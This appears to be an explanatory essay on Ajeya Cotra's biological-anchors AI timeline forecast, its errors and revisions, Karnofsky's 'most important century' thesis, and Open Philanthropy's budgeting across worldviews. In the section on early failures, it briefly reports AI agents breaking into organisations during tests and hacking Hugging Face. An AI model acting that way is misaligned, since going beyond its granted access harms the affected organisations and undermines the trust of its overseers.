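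Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, thought instead that the forecast was probably too late. He didn't believe the brain's compute constrains how much an AI would need, because one new idea can change the requirement completely. Nobody could have built a useful aeroplane in 1900 by spending more on the methods of the day, yet by 1920 they were common. He also argued that if existing methods would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones before then.

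Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with shorter timelines, had put his own estimates into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that a method that gives 2030 as easily as 2050 must be getting its answer from the user's intuition. Kokotajlo said that, in his case, playing with the model had changed his intuitions. Yudkowsky was right that the anchors allow a wide range of dates. But splitting the forecast into four quantities lets people check each one later, which they can't do with a hunch.

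The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks Cotra was right that progress would come from more compute and steady gains in efficiency, and he sees no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected. He also thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. Another blogger, Nostalgebraist, had complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two inputs and that she had spent her time on the wrong ones. Cotra herself admitted to Wiblin that she had kept wanting to write about hardware, where she could say things that "didn't sound stupid", even though the forecast depended mostly on vaguer guesses.

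### The input that was wrong

The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's inputs with figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times more efficient each year, close to the rate in the illustration above, but the actual figure was 3.0. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close. Multiplying the three inputs together, she expected effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

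Her main source on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. She wrote in the report that she had spent the least time on this input. Even without her adjustment, a halving every 16 months is only about a 1.7-fold gain each year, so most of the error came from relying on that study. Researchers later found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

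At 10.7-fold a year, the gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude in the illustration closes in about 11 years, which moves the date from around 2050 to around 2031. Correcting only the algorithmic rate moves it to the early 2030s. Crox got 2030 when he put Epoch's numbers into a later model built on Cotra's. Alexander is impressed that this matches what forecasters now believe, but agreement with current opinion is a weak test. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody knows whether $10^{35}$ is close to the right number.

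Cotra had also told Wiblin that the proper approach would have been to model the uncertainty in all four quantities, not just $C$. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research later made the same criticism, and argued that fixing the other three made her model overconfident. Under her model, transformative AI had less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as today's typical forecast.

One correction would make the forecast later. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size, not to its size raised to the power of 0.75. A model 1,000 times larger would therefore need 1,000 times as much data instead of 178 times. The extra factor of 5.6 would delay the date in the original illustration by two or three years. But the same finding showed developers how to get better models from a given amount of compute, which is itself algorithmic progress.

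Hardware prices have recently become less predictable. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, estimated that the price of compute fell by an average of around 30% a year over the past decade, slightly faster than Cotra assumed. Yet the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026 because demand exceeded supply. He estimated the industry's capital spending in 2026 at about $600 billion, or roughly 2% of American GDP. That money pays for many companies' data centres, which also serve customers, whereas Cotra's 1% was for a single project.

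### Cotra's dates since 2021

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median forecast to 2040. A reader noted in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. Her revision therefore doesn't quite match Alexander's account, which blames one bad input.

When Cotra returned to the podcast in 2026, she expected AI to do any remote computer job better than the best human expert "probably in the early 2030s". Robots and chip factories under AI control might follow within a year or two.

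She has also replaced "transformative AI" with narrower milestones. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines parity as the point when losing the AIs would slow a field more than losing all the humans. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt gives her medians as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in everything that goes into producing AI, including chips and power plants. His own are early 2031 and late 2034, though his second milestone also includes the ability to win wars. These milestones differ from the 2021 growth threshold, but very fast growth would be much easier to imagine if AI could do most of the work of making more AI. Cotra's median for that is now about 20 years earlier than her old median for transformative AI.

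Her short-range forecasts have also been too cautious. One of her January 2026 predictions in Planned Obsolescence was about time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. METR, the evaluation group where she now works, had measured about five hours for the best model, and she predicted 24 by December. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. By March, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

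She had also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December. In July, Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion.

Some forecasters expect important milestones even sooner. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Amodei, whose company sells AI, said in January that AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if the trend continues.

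Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, puts the range of current discussion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who don't expect today's methods to produce transformative AI. Forecasts vary partly because people define the same milestone differently. In her 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a conference panel in New York where about seven of ten speakers expected artificial general intelligence by 2030, which the moderator had defined as AI that can do everything humans can. Yet eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When she pressed some of them, they fell back on a weaker definition and said that AI meeting it more or less existed already.

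In 2021 she had noticed a similar inconsistency in a survey of AI researchers, who gave later dates for AI doing certain individual tasks than for AI doing all tasks. Her preferred remedy is for people to make detailed short-range forecasts, explain how these follow from their wider views, and check over time who was right. She ran a call for proposals at Open Philanthropy that led to a panel of this kind at the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and people with strong forecasting records about the next six months, year and five years.

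People disagree even more about physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, debated when AI systems and their robots could keep themselves running and growing if everybody died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He had seen pavement delivery robots working well six years earlier, and they still aren't everywhere. He expects trouble with robots' hands, batteries and repairs. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough brains, which AI progress would supply. Lee's doubts also matter for Cotra's original definition of transformative AI, because an economy that doubles every three years has to build things as well as write software.

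### Early failures and politics

Cotra made two other predictions in 2021 that people can now check. She expected AI systems in fairly important jobs to fail visibly, in ways that resembled the worst fears about more powerful ones. She thought one such failure might get everyone's attention even if it fell far short of a catastrophe. The first part has happened. Claude models broke into real organisations during tests, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after Wiblin recorded his July episode.

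She also thought AI safety might inevitably become a top political issue, like climate change, and that its small circle of advocates should think harder about how to talk to the public. By the end of 2025, polls showed little sign of this. In Gallup's December poll, 1% of Americans named advances in computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she expected the figure to be only 2% a year later. She found the measure awkward because it counts only people's top concern, and would have preferred one that ranked AI among all the issues they care about.

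## Could this be the most important century, and how much should a funder stake on it?

Cotra's dates mattered so much to Karnofsky because of what he thought would follow. In his August 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, he made three claims:

- People, or their digital descendants, could eventually build a stable civilisation across the whole galaxy.
- Automating science could bring that about in ten years, or even one, instead of 100,000.
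- AI could supply the automation this century.

If all three are right, people alive this century may decide what that civilisation values and who runs it, for billions of years. Karnofsky thought this could turn out wonderfully or terribly.

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities with strong evidence behind them, such as those that hand out malaria nets. For years he told people who worried about AI that such large claims needed much better support. Much of *The Most Important Century*, the essay series on his blog Cold Takes, argues that he had set the bar too high.

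### Growth that can't go on

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposes that the world economy keeps growing at 2% a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years its size, as a multiple of today's, would be

$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3\times10^{70}$$

The galaxy contains at most about $5.4\times10^{69}$ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in 8,200 years without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy. Yet people have been farming for longer than 8,200 years.

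So growth at this rate has to end. He says it could fade into stagnation, be cut off by a catastrophe, or accelerate until it hits physical limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years.

Karnofsky concludes that every view of the future is strange. If growth slows for good, we live at the tail end of the fastest growth there will ever be. If people settle the galaxy in 100,000 years rather than this century, we still live at the very beginning, because 100,000 years is less than a pixel on a timeline of the galaxy. Someone who thinks it will never happen has to rule it out for all time, less than a century after the first spaceflight.

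Some readers objected that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more material. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky grants that one atom might somehow support several world economies, but only if human life had changed beyond recognition. Others asked why they should care now about a limit thousands of years away. Karnofsky explains in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would.

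The second objection is stronger. Our era does look special from that distance, but so would any century within thousands of years of it. Karnofsky told Wiblin that today's growth rate is "not going anywhere that crazy this century", since 2% a year would make the economy only about five times larger by 2100. The arithmetic makes a sudden change more plausible, but it doesn't show when one will come.

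His colleague David Roodman tried to estimate a date from economic history. Growth was below 0.1% a year for most of the human past and has exceeded 2% since the Industrial Revolution. Roodman fitted a curve to this acceleration that reaches infinity this century, which Karnofsky takes to mean that growth would reach whatever limits exist. But he acknowledges that people still debate whether the curve has the right shape. Growth has also been fairly steady for several generations, so the forecast requires the old acceleration to resume.

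### Scientists that can be copied

Karnofsky thinks AI could restart a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, the ideas produced more resources, and the resources supported more people. That loop broke when families stopped having more children as they grew richer. Software could restore it, because anyone with enough computers can copy a program.

He imagined an AI system that could do everything people do to advance science and technology, and called it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. Training such a system would cost far more than running it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, became good by playing an enormous number of games against itself, but once trained it was cheap to copy.

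Suppose, using figures from Cotra's forecast, that training the first automated scientist takes a year and $10^{31}$ operations, the low end of her range, and that each copy needs $10^{16}$ operations a second to run. The computers used for training could then run about 30 million copies at once. Those copies could work on cheaper chips and better algorithms, which would make it possible to run more copies.

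Karnofsky thinks this is possible mainly because human brains already do science. They are small and made of cheap materials, and they learn the job within a lifetime. This is a good argument that a machine could eventually do science too, but it doesn't show how much that would cost. Karnofsky agreed that growth wouldn't explode if running one automated scientist required the resources of the whole world economy.

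Karnofsky's main example of what such scientists might invent is digital people, exact simulations of human beings. Their owners could run them at any speed and copy them at any moment. An employer could take its best worker, fresh from a holiday, and make as many copies as a project needed. Researchers could give one copy of a person good nutrition and another copy bad, a cleaner test than any randomised trial. The same control could be horrifying, because whoever ran the computers could torture the people inside, or program a colony in space to reset itself whenever the president lost an election. Karnofsky thinks one group's values could last for billions of years this way, though he later listed this kind of lock-in among the series' weak points.

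He also thought digital people would probably be conscious. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which someone replaces your neurons one at a time with devices that fire in exactly the same way. You would never notice a change, since your brain would still reach the same conclusions. But this only means that you would believe and report the same things, and the dispute is about whether experience always accompanies those beliefs and reports.

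The galactic civilisation depends heavily on digital people. Cotra, who had looked into space travel for Open Philanthropy, said that settling other stars with living humans was "fairly dicey to defend". The ships would have to be huge, dust would batter them at high speed, and no one at home would make any money from the trip. Computers could travel in craft the size of a football, sent in large numbers so that some could be lost. Karnofsky said that if digital people were impossible, he would put the chance of an equally strange future at about 50%.

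Karnofsky relied mostly on Cotra's biological anchors to estimate when transformative AI might arrive. Cold Takes gives it a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He admitted that AI forecasting had no mature field of experts comparable to climatology. He didn't think it was crazy to dismiss the estimates for that reason, but he disagreed, partly because people who wait for a consensus may miss their best chances to help. He also guessed that the best way to track AI progress might be by the length of the tasks an AI could handle, starting with those that take a person one second. METR's time horizon now measures something similar.

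### The odds against any one century

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, had argued that any given century is unlikely to be the most influential one. If civilisation lasts a million centuries and you know nothing else about them, the chance that yours matters most is one in a million. Karnofsky's position strengthens this argument against him, because a galactic civilisation that lasts for billions of years would include many more centuries that could be the most influential.

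He replies in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that we have many reasons to think this century is special before we look at AI. For example, if growth like today's can last at most another 82 centuries, and the most important century is one of fast growth, the starting odds are closer to one in 80 than one in a million, and evidence about AI could plausibly overcome them.

This answers the objection well enough to justify looking at the evidence, but even if AI transforms the world this century, this century may not be the most important. Other upheavals followed the Industrial Revolution. AI could change as much as the Industrial Revolution did and still be one of several such revolutions before anything settles permanently.

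MacAskill has since moved much closer to Karnofsky's view of the pace of change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They think this would happen even if AI systems didn't improve themselves and developers soon stopped adding compute.

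### The work that machines can't do

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* sets out a different objection, from economists. Technology made televisions and food cheap but did much less for healthcare and education. Because people still need those services, the services take up a growing share of income and slow growth. This is the Baumol effect, and Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson found in American data that such uneven progress has slowed overall productivity growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the same reasoning to research, where automating most of the steps has a very different effect from automating all of them.

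A simple formula shows why. Suppose a share $s$ of research time goes on steps that AI can't speed up, and AI does the rest $k$ times faster. If the steps have to happen one after another, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/k}$$

However large $k$ becomes, the overall speedup can never exceed $1/s$. If half the time is spent waiting for clinical trials, permits or slow experiments, research can at most double in speed.

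In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls this the weakest point in his series and asks what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of the work. The formula would then limit the speed-up to 100-fold, which is still an explosion by any normal standard. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade needs only a tenfold speed-up, so it could still happen with 10% of the work at human pace. Karnofsky's automated scientist could, by definition, do all the mental work. The real dispute is therefore over how much physical delays and legal permission would slow progress, and neither side can settle that from theory.

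### Has anything sped up yet?

US economic growth is still far below Cotra's threshold for transformative AI, which is 20–30% a year for the whole world. Axios reported in November 2026 that American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because companies were investing so heavily in AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for year-over-year growth in the past two years.

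An explosion would probably show up first inside the AI companies, though, and the evidence there is mixed. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. The rise is very fast, but leading a quarter of the work does not come close to removing the bottlenecks. If that 26% had taken no time and everything else had gone at the old pace, the formula gives a speed-up of only about 1.35 times.

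Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not significantly sped up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains. AI could be contributing a lot while progress stays on trend, if each new advance is harder to find. The October report still deserves more weight than the interview remark because it is backed by measurements.

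### Three worldviews and one budget

A funder can't wait for these questions to be settled. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he had heard two arguments for spending on AI risk. The one he preferred starts from the evidence that something enormous may happen soon, and it holds up even if you value the far future quite conservatively. The other is that the future could contain so many people that even a tiny chance of protecting it outweighs everything else. Cotra's job was to work out how much of Open Philanthropy's money should depend on the second kind of reasoning.

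The foundation divided its giving among three worldviews, by which Cotra meant mixtures of moral beliefs, factual beliefs and ways of working. Longtermism holds that protecting the long-run future is a main moral priority, because most people who could ever live would live then. The other two are near-termist, one focused on people and the other also including animals. Near-termists at the foundation also cared about future generations, and funded work to eradicate malaria partly for their sake, but they resisted letting one philosophical argument override all their other goals.

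Cotra described three ways to split the money.

A funder can divide its money **by credence**, giving each worldview a share that matches how likely the funder thinks it is to be right. This is simple, but it ignores how much good would be possible if each view were right.

A funder who divides money by what is at stake multiplies their credence in each view by the good money could do if that view were right, then gives everything to the view with the highest result. Suppose the funder's credence in longtermism is only 1%, but under longtermism a dollar can do ten billion times as much good as a dollar spent on people today. One per cent of ten billion is 100 million, so the whole budget goes to longtermism. The same reasoning favours animals over people among near-termists. Cotra thought that even if an animal counts for 0.001% as much as a person, most near-term money should go to animals,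 because there are so many of them and helping them is so cheap.

Fairness agreements are one way to divide money between the worldviews. If three people, each with a different worldview, each got a third of the money before knowing what the world is like, they could all gain by agreeing in advance to pass money to whoever turns out to have the best opportunities. Cotra's example was a world almost free of extinction risk, where the longtermist would hand money over in return for a larger share in dangerous worlds. Wiblin suggested a world with no animals, where the animal advocate's share would go to helping people.

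It is hard to decide what the three people knew when they made these agreements. If they bargained in the 1800s, the one concerned with poverty might have chosen to spend heavily in the middle of the twentieth century. If they bargained before the universe began, the longtermist would have traded away almost everything for more influence in the largest possible universe, which might not be ours. Cotra's favourite version starts from what the foundation's own staff expected around 2010, so a worldview gets more money when its opportunities turn out surprisingly good. Wiblin rightly found that starting point arbitrary. Cotra suggested allocating only about a quarter of the money this way, and wanted a mix of all three methods.

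### The train to crazy town

Cotra compared following philosophy wherever it leads to riding "a train going to crazy town". Near-termists get off before the conclusion that only reducing the risk of extinction matters. She stayed on past that point and found that the arguments led to still stranger conclusions.

In Cotra's coin-and-boxes case, God flips a coin and makes either ten numbered boxes or ten billion, with one person in each. You wake up and see that your box is number three. If you started at 50/50, you should now be almost certain that there are only ten boxes, because you were a billion times more likely to get that number if there were ten. The doomsday argument treats our place in history as the box number, so being this early suggests that few people will come after us. You can avoid this conclusion by counting your own existence as evidence for the world with more people,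 which brings you back to 50/50. But then you should also be certain that the universe is infinite, whatever physicists find. The simulation argument gives a different reason to value the future less. If a vast future civilisation uses even 0.1% of its resources to simulate times like ours, almost everyone who seems to live now is in a simulation, and by Cotra's estimate the future is worth at most 1,000 times the present. In the example of the 1% credence, longtermism's score would then fall from 100 million to ten.

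Ten still favors spending on the far future, but only if money can change that future as reliably as it can buy malaria nets. Cotra drew no firm conclusion and abandoned the project without publishing it. She kept working mainly on existential risk, but came away with more sympathy for people who stop following such arguments earlier. Her response seems fair, since one assumption about how our descendants entertain themselves can change the argument's answer by a factor of ten million.

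She also had practical reasons for spreading the money. Longtermist work might show no results in a donor's lifetime, and the foundation didn't want its whole experiment in careful giving to depend on it. Alexander Berger, who ran the near-termist side, stressed this point more in 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* (2021). Funding for campaigns against caged hens had grown more than tenfold because donors could see the early ones working. He also said the longtermist team was spending well below its budget because it didn't know where to put the money. Karnofsky, who led that team, largely agreed. He said his favourite alignment research could help, but he couldn't claim that even this work was making anyone noticeably safer. In 2021, then, a shortage of good projects limited longtermist spending more than any theory of how to divide the budget.

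Cotra said in her interview that Open Philanthropy was already moving from three worldviews towards 10 or 20 smaller buckets. Staff would estimate what a dollar achieved in each, then argue about what the estimates left out, such as poor feedback or the risk of fooling themselves. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its present structure looks more like those buckets. It makes grants through separate funds for causes that include farm animal welfare, lead poisoning, biosecurity and AI, and other donors can add money to the funds they prefer. The Abundance and Growth Fund began in 2025 with a commitment of at least $120 million, four years after Cotra said she might like to include economic growth as a worldview.
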